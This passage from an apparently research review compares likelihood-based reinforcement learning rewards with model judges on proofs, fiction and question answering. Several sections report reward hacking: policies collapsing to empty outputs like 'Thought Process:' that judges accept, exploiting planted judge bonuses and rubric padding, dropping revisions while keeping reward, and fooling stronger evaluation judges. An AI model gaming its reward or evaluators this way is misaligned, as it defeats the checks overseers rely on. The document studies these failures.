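Meanwhile the trace shrank from 474 tokens to 9, of which about four were text. Qwen's shrank from 226 to 5, all formatting. Without the trace, the method is just an indirect form of SFT. Another result supports this reading. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the proof's probability over 32 traces instead of using one, Llama's score stayed at −1.1124, so it no longer mattered which trace the model wrote.

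Some of the 87 nats probably came from the disappearance itself, since the untrained model's traces had made the references less probable.

The same reward had a very different effect on short answers. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems with brief final answers, Llama's traces got shorter early in training and then recovered to about 300 tokens. The trained model's perplexity on the correct answers was 2.21, compared with 2.63 for SFT, so reasoning made those answers more probable than direct imitation did.

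To look for a cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from an untrained model for each of 100 problems. When all the proof problems were pooled, trace length had almost no relation to the log-probability of the reference. Within a single problem, longer traces clearly went with lower log-probabilities. Only the pattern within problems matters in group-relative training, and it pushes the policy toward shorter traces. They found no such correlation with the probability reward, which fits the 470-token traces in the table. The correlation explains how the collapse begins, but it also appeared on MATH, where the traces grew back, so it doesn't explain why the collapse lasts.

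They tried several ways to stop the collapse. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the traces long. So did a penalty on short traces, which deducted reward for each token by which a trace fell short of a threshold, set between 100 and 500 tokens. With either penalty, the reference ended up less probable than without it.

The third remedy, a warm start, addressed the possibility that the models weren't used to seeing a trace before a proof. Kwiatkowski and colleagues first trained the model to write the references after its own traces, without training the traces, and then began reinforcement learning. Traces now settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, and the likelihood stayed close to SFT's. So a trace doesn't have to hurt, but they saw no sign that it helped within the compute they had.

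Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest two reasons why reasoning may not help with long answers. The first is that a long trace contains many tokens but receives a single reward, so the model needs a lot of training to learn which parts were useful. They are not convinced by this explanation, because the penalty on short traces should then have helped by preserving long ones until they improved. The second is that a long answer, unlike a three-token one, gives the model room to reason internally as it writes.

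Another, simpler reason may be that the scorer predicts each token of a proof using all the earlier human-written tokens. If the proof opens with "Suppose, for contradiction", that phrase gives the scorer the strategy for all later tokens, whether or not the trace contained it. A trace can raise the probability only of tokens that the preceding text doesn't already make predictable. Those may be nearly all the tokens in a short answer but very few in a proof.

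None of this explains why Tang and colleagues did beat SFT on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think the critical difference is training. Tang and colleagues trained for roughly ten times as long, with 64 or 128 prompts per update instead of 8 and a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. Their models were also larger. In the smaller experiment, JEPO scored very slightly better than SFT with Llama and slightly worse with Qwen (−1.0218 against −1.0172), so the comparison is inconclusive. If the explanation is right, likelihood rewards can teach a model to reason about proofs, but they need much more compute than SFT and the gain takes a long time to appear.

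### What a likelihood score can hide

A more basic weakness of these proof experiments is that they measure success by the same quantity they train, the probability of a reference, but on unseen references. Improvement on these references shows that the model has not just memorized its training set, but not that it writes better proofs. Tang and colleagues did not score any proofs written by the model, arguing that even the best models struggle to assess such long answers. The reward is used because these tasks lack a verifier, but that lack also makes the reward hard to test.

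Short answers offer a way to check the measure itself, because there a researcher can observe both likelihood and correctness. These are the figures from Kwiatkowski and colleagues for Llama on MATH:

| Training | Perplexity of the correct answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 17.1% |
| SFT, no trace | 2.6 | 14.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 42.7% |
| Log-probability reward | 2.2 | 43.3% |

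SFT improved perplexity by a factor of about 25, yet the model solved slightly fewer problems than before. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved three times as many problems as the SFT model, but its perplexity was five times worse. Choosing between these two models by perplexity would have selected the one that solved fewer problems.

Tang and colleagues saw the same split on Numina, where ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy without making held-out references more likely. They point out that it raises the total probability of all the answers the verifier accepts, so the particular answer in the dataset need not become more probable. This should matter even more for proofs, which can differ in method as well as notation.

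The likelihood of a proof has another limitation. The model that scores the proof predicts each token from the human author's earlier tokens, so even if it would have made a mistake on the second line, it sees the correct version before predicting the third. When it writes a proof by itself, nobody corrects it, and one early error can invalidate everything that follows.

The tie between the log-probability reward and SFT doesn't show which model would write better proofs. A large difference seems unlikely here, because with the trace gone the two models had nearly the same training. Tang and colleagues' advantage over SFT is harder to interpret. Their longer training may have improved mathematical planning or brought the model closer to the style of Numina's proofs, and either would raise a likelihood score.

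The finding about the SFT part has the same problem. Removing that part made held-out references less probable, but raising their probability is what the SFT part does. Someone would have to read the proofs to tell whether it also improves them.

### Chapters that people compared

Gurung and Lapata did ask people to read the results. They bought 30 popular novels published in 2024 or later, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. Twenty-two novels supplied 1,004 chapters for training, four supplied 162 for validation, and the other four supplied 181 for testing.

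For each chapter, the policy received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of events so far, notes on three main characters, the text of the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It used these to write a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model, Qwen 2.5 7B, then wrote the chapter from the plan. The alternatives were the original model without a plan, the original model with a plan from an untrained model, and a model trained with SFT on the training chapters.

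For each pair of methods, Gurung and Lapata took five chapters from each of the four test novels and had one creative-writing annotator compare the two versions of each chapter. Each comparison took about half an hour. On overall quality, annotators preferred the trained method to the model without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to the model with an untrained plan 64.7% of the time.

These percentages leave out ties, and with 20 judgements per comparison it is easier to think in counts:

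| Comparison (7B model) | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan against no plan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained plan against untrained plan | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Untrained plan against no plan | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Trained plan against SFT | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The comparison with the untrained plan isolates the reward's contribution, because both sides plan before writing. Chance alone would give 11 or more wins out of 17 about one time in six. The result against no plan is stronger, since chance would produce one at least that good only about one time in 40. But that result also includes the benefit of planning itself, and the untrained plan had already beaten no plan by 12 to 6. The evidence that the training improved the chapters is therefore only suggestive.

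The results with a smaller model are a little more reason for caution. When Gurung and Lapata repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained plan beat no plan by only 9 to 8. It beat the untrained plan by 10 to 6 overall, but readers preferred the untrained plan for creativity and for language. Gurung and Lapata suggest that larger models are better at learning useful reasoning for this task, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two model sizes.

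The lopsided result against SFT is much less likely to be luck. The SFT model repeated itself badly, and readers disliked its chapters even after a program had cut off the most obvious repetition. Gurung and Lapata attribute this to overfitting, and about a thousand chapters from 22 books is a small dataset for imitating novelists. Their method trains only the plan, so the model that writes the prose never changes and can't overfit in this way. This looks like a practical advantage when references are scarce.

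The correlation of 0.33 between likelihood gain and readers' preferences comes from the same experiment, but readers were comparing chapters from different methods, such as a trained plan and no plan. During training, the reward must rank 16 plans that the same policy wrote for the same chapter, which is probably harder because these plans may differ much less.

### Larger tests with model judges

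Human readers are slow and expensive, which is why the sample was so small. Two other teams used model judges to evaluate far more text. The judges' errors affect the results, but at least the measure is no longer the probability that the method trains the model to raise.

*OPERA* reports the most striking results. Its reward for writing tasks combines a trace's rank within its group with a bonus for moments of self-correction that make the reference more probable. Llama 3.1 8B's average score across four writing measures and a mathematics benchmark rose from 18.47 to 40.97. But the final score reflects the whole training process, not just this reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model went through SFT on 20,000 examples that a 32-billion-parameter model had helped to generate, and the later training included mathematics problems with a verifier.

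A smaller experiment in the same paper tested whether reasoning matters for writing at all. Without training Qwen3-8B, the researchers gave it reasoning traces from three stronger models and had it write the final text. Its score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8, depending on which model supplied the traces. Better traces can therefore lead to better writing, although a stronger model's trace may already contain some good sentences to copy. The experiment did not test whether a likelihood reward would lead a model to produce such traces.

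In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B on two tasks with long answers. In one, the model revised a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments, and the authors' real revision was the reference. In the other, it answered medical questions. The references averaged 258 and 116 tokens, respectively. OpenAI's o4-mini compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, and every pair was shown in both orders so that position could not decide the outcome. A score of 50% means no improvement.

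| Training signal | Paragraph revision | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, averaged over tokens | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| Mean token probability | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Token probabilities weighted by variation | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The same, with rubric checks | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| The same, with rubric checks and selected prompts | 63.7% | 57.6% |

(Xu and colleagues label the log-probability baseline "VeriFree", although the method of that name uses the probability without the logarithm.)

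The log-probability reward did not beat the untrained model on either task. With roughly 2,400 test paragraphs, 49.5% is effectively a tie. Kwiatkowski and colleagues concluded that this reward was the only one to do well in all their settings, and that the mean token probability came slightly behind it on long answers. The judge ranked the two rewards in the opposite order. Xu and colleagues left out the SFT part of the gradient, so the two experiments are not identical, but this is the kind of disagreement one would expect if likelihood and quality are only loosely related.

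#### Why long references drown out the signal

Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of plain averages to how few tokens depend on the reasoning. In the long references they inspected, typically only 2–3% of tokens changed much in probability from one reasoning trace to another. The rest were function words, predictable facts and matters of style.

Suppose a reference has $t$ tokens, and a good trace raises the probability of exactly one of them by $\delta$. The other tokens vary at random and independently, with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. In the average over all tokens, the useful difference shrinks to $\delta/t$, while the noise shrinks only to about $\sigma_0/\sqrt{t}$. Their ratio is

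$$\frac{\delta/t}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{t}}=\frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{t}}$$

If $\delta$ is ten times $\sigma_0$, the good trace stands out by two standard deviations in a 25-token reference and by only half a standard deviation in a 400-token one. If the noise in different tokens is positively correlated, the ratio falls faster, in proportion to $1/t$.

Logarithms make this worse. When the model assigns a token a very low probability, often because the author formats text differently, the token's log-probability can swing between −4 and −25 while its actual probability barely changes. In one group of traces, summing log-probabilities ranked a trace in which the model gave up on the task above one in which it understood the required revision. The second trace scored lower because it made a single token, the section number "2", less likely.

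The remedy is to give more weight to tokens whose probability varies a lot between traces. This produced the improvement from 54.3% to 57.8% on paragraph revision. The result fits the earlier suspicion about proofs, because if only a few tokens depend on the trace, a policy loses little reward by no longer using the trace.

#### A different kind of collapse

The higher scores in the table depended on rubric checks as well as the likelihood signal. These checks reject a group of answers that miss basic requirements. Without them, the policy sometimes stopped revising the paragraph altogether and still earned high rewards. Presumably this is because a revised paragraph shares most of its words with the original, so a trace that leads to copying can still make most of the reference probable. A likelihood curve would not have shown this problem, so someone had to read the paragraphs to find it.

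Supervised fine-tuning on the same references did not solve the problem either, and it made the model worse at revision than before training. The full method also improved scores on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, but only by 0.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

In these experiments the trace did not disappear. On paragraph revision, the average output, counting both trace and answer, grew from about 900 tokens to 1,900 with the full method and to 1,700 with the mean token probability. On medical questions it grew from 800 to 1,200 with both. Three things might explain the contrast with the 3-billion-parameter models. Qwen3-14B could already reason at length before this training. The reward had no SFT part, so the policy could not raise its score by learning to write the reference without a trace. And the revision prompts contained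 over 4,000 tokens of paper and reviewers' comments, which gave the model something to work out before writing. Adding the SFT part back to this setup would show whether that alone is enough to make the trace disappear.

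## Whether likelihood rewards reduce dependence on judges

Reference-likelihood rewards are appealing partly because they remove judges from training. Much of the evidence above about revised paragraphs and creative writing still comes from model judges. Using a judge to compare finished models is less risky than using it as the reward, because a policy in training will repeat whatever the judge mistakenly approves.

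Zhou and colleagues object to using a *model verifier*, a language model that reads the policy's answer and decides whether it matches the reference. They argue that the verifier has to be strong, that it takes up memory alongside the policy during training, and that using it risks *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. The same objections apply to judges used for broader tasks, such as grading an essay against a list of criteria. A reference-likelihood reward seems to avoid all of these problems.

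The expense of running judges is the least serious of their problems, and exploitation is a greater concern. Gupta and Joshi cite one hybrid system that consults a 1.5-billion-parameter model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer, which adds 6% to the time per training step. Another hybrid adds 25.7% to training time. Strong judges are more expensive to run, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason many trainers still use weak ones.

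### Training against a judge

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) found the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, still marked them correct, even though it had the reference answer for comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

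Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to questions from five datasets. The table shows how often each judge accepted them. The last column gives the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a human-labelled test of how well judges mark answers against references.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | VerifyBench accuracy |
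|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B (hardened) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how often it accepts empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B and o1 are 1.4 points apart on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts eleven times as many empty responses as o1. Training changes the answers a policy gives, so it can expose errors in the judge that are too rare to show up in a benchmark.

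To make the hardened judge in the last row, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model responses, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Gupta and Joshi caution that this judge has been tested only on fixed answers, not on those of a policy in training. In another study they cite, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH that used an unprotected judge collapsed. Retraining the judges in a similar way prevented the collapses, but a new search still found tokens that made the hardened judges accept wrong answers 9% to 31% of the time.

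Judges of longer answers usually work from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited as satisfied. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

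Training with the stronger judge still didn't produce better answers overall. When the three frontier models used the rubric to compare medical answers, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, so padding could raise the reward. A better judge can't fix that, because the fault is in the criteria. A reference-likelihood reward avoids this particular fault because it doesn't score the policy's own answer, so padding that answer doesn't raise the reward.

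In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a judge to see how fast a policy would find them. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the same training without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. Real judges may not have flaws this large, so the experiment is better evidence of how fast exploitation happens than of how common it is.

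Training with a judge can also work well, particularly when the judge has a good reference. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o on answers to exam questions with expert references. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree, was above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 across other college subjects. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge raised its mathematics accuracy from 43.4% to 62.7%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose to 58.8%.

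This is the same Qwen model that accepted "Solution" for Zhao and colleagues. It also graded Su and colleagues' test, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that grader accepts. Its agreement with GPT-4o makes this somewhat less likely, though both models accept empty responses. The evidence supports a qualified version of the complaint, which is that policies often exploit weak judges and that stronger judges reduce the problem without eliminating it.

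### The judgement that remains

A reference-likelihood reward still depends on somebody's choice of questions and references. Zhou and colleagues kept only references shorter than seven tokens and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct remove low-quality items, which left about 61,000. Yu and colleagues filtered a similar collection from 231,833 questions to 77,687, partly by having a GPT-4.1 model rate how much reasoning each one required. They told the model to give a low rating to questions too open-ended for anyone to rank the answers clearly, and they discarded every question with that rating. A model judge therefore removed many of the questions that are hard to judge before Yu and colleagues tested their method, which is meant to replace judges.

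The length limit matters too. Yu and colleagues tried replacing their averaged token probabilities with the probability of the whole reference, without limiting its length. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%, on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems.

Mistakes in choosing the data are less dangerous than mistakes in the reward, because the policy can't respond to them. If a filter keeps a bad reference, the policy learns from it, but nothing the policy writes will make the filter keep more bad references. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from an error depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. In one study they cite, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, training with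 a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

The scorer is also a kind of judge. Yu and colleagues describe the probability of the reference as the model's own evaluation of its reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues call it an implicit verifier. An empty phrase like "Solution" is unlikely to earn a high reward, but policies in the proof and paragraph-revision experiments sometimes earned one after dropping their reasoning or leaving a paragraph unrevised. Xu and colleagues added rubric checks, which reintroduced an assessment of the policy's own answers. Even without a separate judge to exploit, a policy can still exploit the reward.

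### Results against verifiers

For general questions with short answers, Zhou and colleagues directly compared VeriFree, their probability reward, with General-Verifier, the small model verifier in the table above. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with each and tested the resulting models on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, multiple-choice benchmarks that cover many academic subjects and need no judge.

| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | Model verifier | VeriFree |
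|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| SuperGPQA | 1.7B | 17.4% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| SuperGPQA | 4B | 24.7% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| SuperGPQA | 8B | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree beat the verifier-based reward in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 1.3 points, while training with either reward added between 6 and 16 points. The verifier-based reward also penalized bad formatting and answers much longer or shorter than the reference, so the two rewards differed in more than the source of the verdict.

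Yu and colleagues compared RLPR with both kinds of verifier on Qwen2.5-7B. They used four general benchmarks and three mathematical ones.

| Reward | Four general benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| VeriFree | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| Model verifier (General Reasoner) | 54.8% | 52.0% |
| Rule verifier | 54.7% | 52.6% |
| RLPR | 56.1% | 53.6% |

The comparison with the rule verifier is better controlled than the one with General Reasoner, because Yu and colleagues trained both models in the first comparison in nearly the same way, while General Reasoner is another team's model. RLPR led the rule verifier by 1.0 point here, 3.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 points with Gemma 2 2B.

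Much of the benefit came from the training questions rather than the reward. Switching from mathematics questions to general ones while keeping a rule verifier added 1.9 points on TheoremQA and 4.3 on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. Replacing the rule verifier with RLPR's reward then added another 3.2 points on TheoremQA and 1.6 on Minerva. Training on general questions evidently helps even with a crude verifier that misses many correct answers.

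The model verifier in these comparisons is also a weak baseline. General Reasoner's training used the same General-Verifier, which Zhao and colleagues found to be 67.7% accurate on VerifyBench. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 84.0%. General-Verifier may be more accurate on the short answers in these training sets, since policies trained with it improved a lot. But neither comparison tests a likelihood reward against a good judge.

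It is hard to say how much a good judge would change the result. Su and colleagues gained 3.9 points in mathematics by replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with a 72-billion-parameter one, a larger gain than RLPR's lead over General Reasoner. But Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker and improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The results do show that a likelihood reward can match a small model verifier on short answers, which is useful if the alternative is training and running one.

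### Agreement with human labels

A more direct test is whether a reward agrees with people about which answers are right. Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from an existing model and had annotators mark them. They kept 50 prompts from a general dataset and 50 from a mathematical one, all with at least one right and one wrong response. Then they calculated the *ROC-AUC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response receives a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

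$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr\left[R_{\text{correct}}>R_{\text{wrong}}\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\left[R_{\text{correct}}=R_{\text{wrong}}\right]$$

Suppose two correct responses earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong ones earn 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each correct response with each wrong one gives four pairs, and the correct response earns more in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is the accuracy of an oversight signal, as defined earlier, applied to answers that are either right or wrong.

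On general questions, the rule verifier scored 0.61 and the model verifier 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put RLPR's reward at about 0.90, while Yu and colleagues describe it in their paper as at least 20% better than the model verifier. That would be at least 0.89 if they mean percentage points, which fits Gupta and Joshi's figure, but only at least 0.83 if they mean a proportional improvement. The gaps were much smaller in mathematics, where the rule verifier scored 0.95, the model verifier 0.92, and RLPR's reward at least 2% more than the model verifier.

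AUC is a slightly unfair way to compare a graded reward with a yes-or-no verdict, because a verifier that says only yes or no produces many ties. If it accepts a share $t$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1+t-f}{2}$$

A verifier that accepts 22% of correct answers and no wrong ones has an AUC of 0.61. It gives the policy little to learn from, but never rewards a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues say the rule verifier's main flaw is that it misses correct answers. This may be why the large gap in AUC produced a lead of only 1.4 points on general benchmarks after training.

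The kind of error matters as well as the total. Gupta and Joshi cite code-generation experiments that compared two mixes of errors, both with $t-f$ at 0.3. Training ended at a score of 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without errors. They read VeriFree as replacing a model verifier's false acceptances with the false rejections of exact matching, which penalizes correct paraphrases. These results suggest that the replacement is reasonable, especially if a policy could learn to trigger the false acceptances.

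The AUC figures come from a fixed model's answers, so they have the same limitation as VerifyBench. A policy trained for thousands of steps to raise the reference's probability may write traces that are harder for the scorer to rank correctly.

### Who marks the trained model

Likelihood rewards reduce dependence on judges least during evaluation. Multiple-choice tests don't need a judge, but few tasks without verifiers come in that form. Yu and colleagues found that rule-based scripts made errors on other formats, so they graded with a Qwen2.5-7B model and added GPT-4.1 for harder benchmarks such as TheoremQA and Minerva. Those two benchmarks account for 8.1 of the 11.2 points by which RLPR beat General Reasoner, summed over all seven. On the other five, the average lead was 0.6 points. Most of RLPR's lead over General Reasoner, which uses a model verifier, therefore depends on a judge's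 verdicts. Nothing suggests that GPT-4.1 favoured RLPR, and free-form tests may show a real advantage more clearly.

Gupta and Joshi warn that the same method scores differently in papers that use different graders. They cite RLPR and *DARL* (2026), a later method that also trains without a verifier. The main results in these two papers don't show the discrepancy, since they give General Reasoner identical scores on all six benchmarks they share, presumably because *DARL* reused the published figures. The papers on VeriFree and RLPR provide a clearer example. Both include MMLU-Pro scores for the same five models:

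| Model | Zhou and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.3% | 54.5% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (rule verifier) | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Oat-Zero (rule verifier) | 40.5% | 45.8% |
| General Reasoner (model verifier) | 58.7% | 55.4% |

The scores differ by up to 5.3 points, in no consistent direction. General Reasoner beats SimpleRL-Zoo by 7.5 points in one column and 1.3 in the other. The grader may be one cause, and sampling may be another. Yu and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000 questions, which alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the two teams also sampled the models' answers differently. The differences between papers are larger than most of the differences between rewards, so a comparison is of little use unless one team graded all the models in the same way.

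A stronger grader can detect some reward hacking, but not all of it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures hacking by scoring each checkpoint with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, then tracking the gap between their scores. A constant bias in either judge doesn't affect the trend, but a flaw that the policy exploits in both would go unnoticed. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that trained against judges able to reason at length and learned to fool the stronger evaluation judge too, reaching an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version in a model that learned to praise itself. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a model, it scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

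Some of this monitoring may be possible using probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues had their policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. Within each training run, the gap closely tracked the frontier models' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the checkpoint those models rated best. Measuring the gap requires no judge, although Mahmoud and colleagues needed judges to validate it. The measure also cannot detect faults in the rubric itself.

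Likelihood rewards therefore remove only one use of a judge, which is scoring the policy's answers during training. They move other judgements to an earlier stage, when people and models select the questions and references and the policy cannot yet exploit their mistakes. The finished model still needs a judge, but that judge should be somewhat more reliable than usual, because the policy was not trained to score well with a similar one.

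## Where references come from and where they run out

A training run usually needs many references. Gurung and Lapata's 1,004 chapters are at the low end. The runs on proofs and general questions used roughly 50,000 to 80,000, and Cai and colleagues had about 131,000 for their arithmetic puzzle. To get references, trainers can take text that people wrote for other reasons, pay experts to write answers, have a stronger model write them, or wait to see what happens in the world.

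### Text that already exists

Existing text is the easiest source of references because other people have already written it and usually filtered it to some extent. Publishers choose novels, and forum users vote on answers. For their poetry task, Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 English-language poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection.

A published poem doesn't come with a prompt, so someone has to write one. Cai and colleagues had GPT-5 write a short prompt for each poem. Gurung and Lapata did much more work per chapter. They took chapter summaries from the study-guide site SuperSummary and had a 70-billion-parameter model condense them into story sketches, while other steps produced and checked notes on the characters. These choices affect the reward, because a prompt with too little detail makes the published text only one of many reasonable responses, while one with too much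 leaves the model nothing to reason about.

Free text also depends on its owners' permission. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) wanted to build training questions from news articles. They found that many leading outlets, including Reuters and the Associated Press, had barred scraping, so they used five others, including CNN and the *Irish Times*.

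### Answers made to order

Some of the best figures on commissioned answers come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), a test set of 1,320 tasks. Recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, built the tasks from their own work. Each task has a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert 7 hours on average, and a few take weeks. At least three people reviewed each task.

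The price of a reference answer depends on who writes it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) values lawyers' time at $125 an hour if they came through a data company and $1,000 if they came through partner firms. These rates are imputed, since much of the work was unpaid. At those rates, a seven-hour answer would cost $875 or $7,000 before review. A thousand such answers would cost at least $875,000, and fifty thousand would cost at least $43.75 million and take 350,000 hours, or about 175 working years. Short answers are far cheaper, but a trainer probably can't commission day-long professional work in the quantities used for proofs.

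A stronger model can write references for much less money. Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the references for their arithmetic puzzle and discarded every puzzle it could not solve, so the dataset contains only puzzles within GPT-5's ability. A program can check those answers, but on a task without a verifier, a judge would have to decide which of the stronger model's answers are good enough to use as references.

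Model-written references are becoming realistic for professional work. In 2025, expert graders rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products in GDPval as good as or better than the human expert's, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were improving roughly linearly. Human and model references are also becoming harder to distinguish. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the economic value of AI output with the energy used to produce it, uses two references for each of 220 GDPval tasks, one written by an expert alone and one by an expert with AI help. It treats the unassisted answer as primary so that the results do not depend on which model helped.

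### One reference or several comparisons

Judging is much quicker than writing, but judging time varies greatly with the material. The table compares the GDPval figures with timings from two studies of human feedback, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) and *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025).

| What the person does | Average time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Records a preference about a model's responses | Just under 1 minute | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
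| Records it and explains the reasons | About 6 minutes | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Ranks two long answers to a difficult query | 7 minutes | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
| Compares finished professional work | Over 1 hour | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Produces the professional work | 7 hours | Patwardhan and colleagues |

A rubric probably costs something in between. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), human-written rubrics average 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert questions in science and mathematics. If each criterion took five minutes to write, an expert rubric would take an hour and a half, and someone would then have to apply it. In JudgmentBench, practicing lawyers both scored legal documents against rubrics and compared them in pairs. The comparisons took less than half as long and matched the intended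 order of quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores. The exercise produced 3,069 judgments for about $48,500 of lawyers' time, or roughly $16 each.

Based on the GDPval figures, writing one reference takes at most as much work as seven comparisons, and the reference can then be used to score every trace the policy generates for that prompt. Gurung and Lapata's policy generated 16 plans per chapter. A person would need 15 comparisons just to find the best of them, and another 15 each time the policy returned to that chapter.

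That calculation makes references look better than they are, because trainers rarely ask people to compare every attempt. They usually train a reward model on a sample of comparisons and use it to score the rest, including attempts at new prompts, whereas a reference works for only one prompt. However, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. References are clearly cheaper when the text already exists or when people would otherwise have to assess every attempt. If a trainer has to commission references, comparisons may well be better value.

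### Abundant or scarce?

Cai and colleagues argue that verifiers are scarce, but that many fields without one have abundant expert demonstrations, such as front-end software and long-form scientific writing, where examples are plentiful online. This seems right as far as it goes. The web contains far more competent answers than any training run described here has used.

Their own experiments show how much work it can take to turn plentiful text into a usable dataset. Two of their three tasks have verifiers, and a model wrote the references for one of those. For the third, which has no verifier, they had to build a poetry dataset themselves because existing benchmarks for open-ended work came with no official training data.

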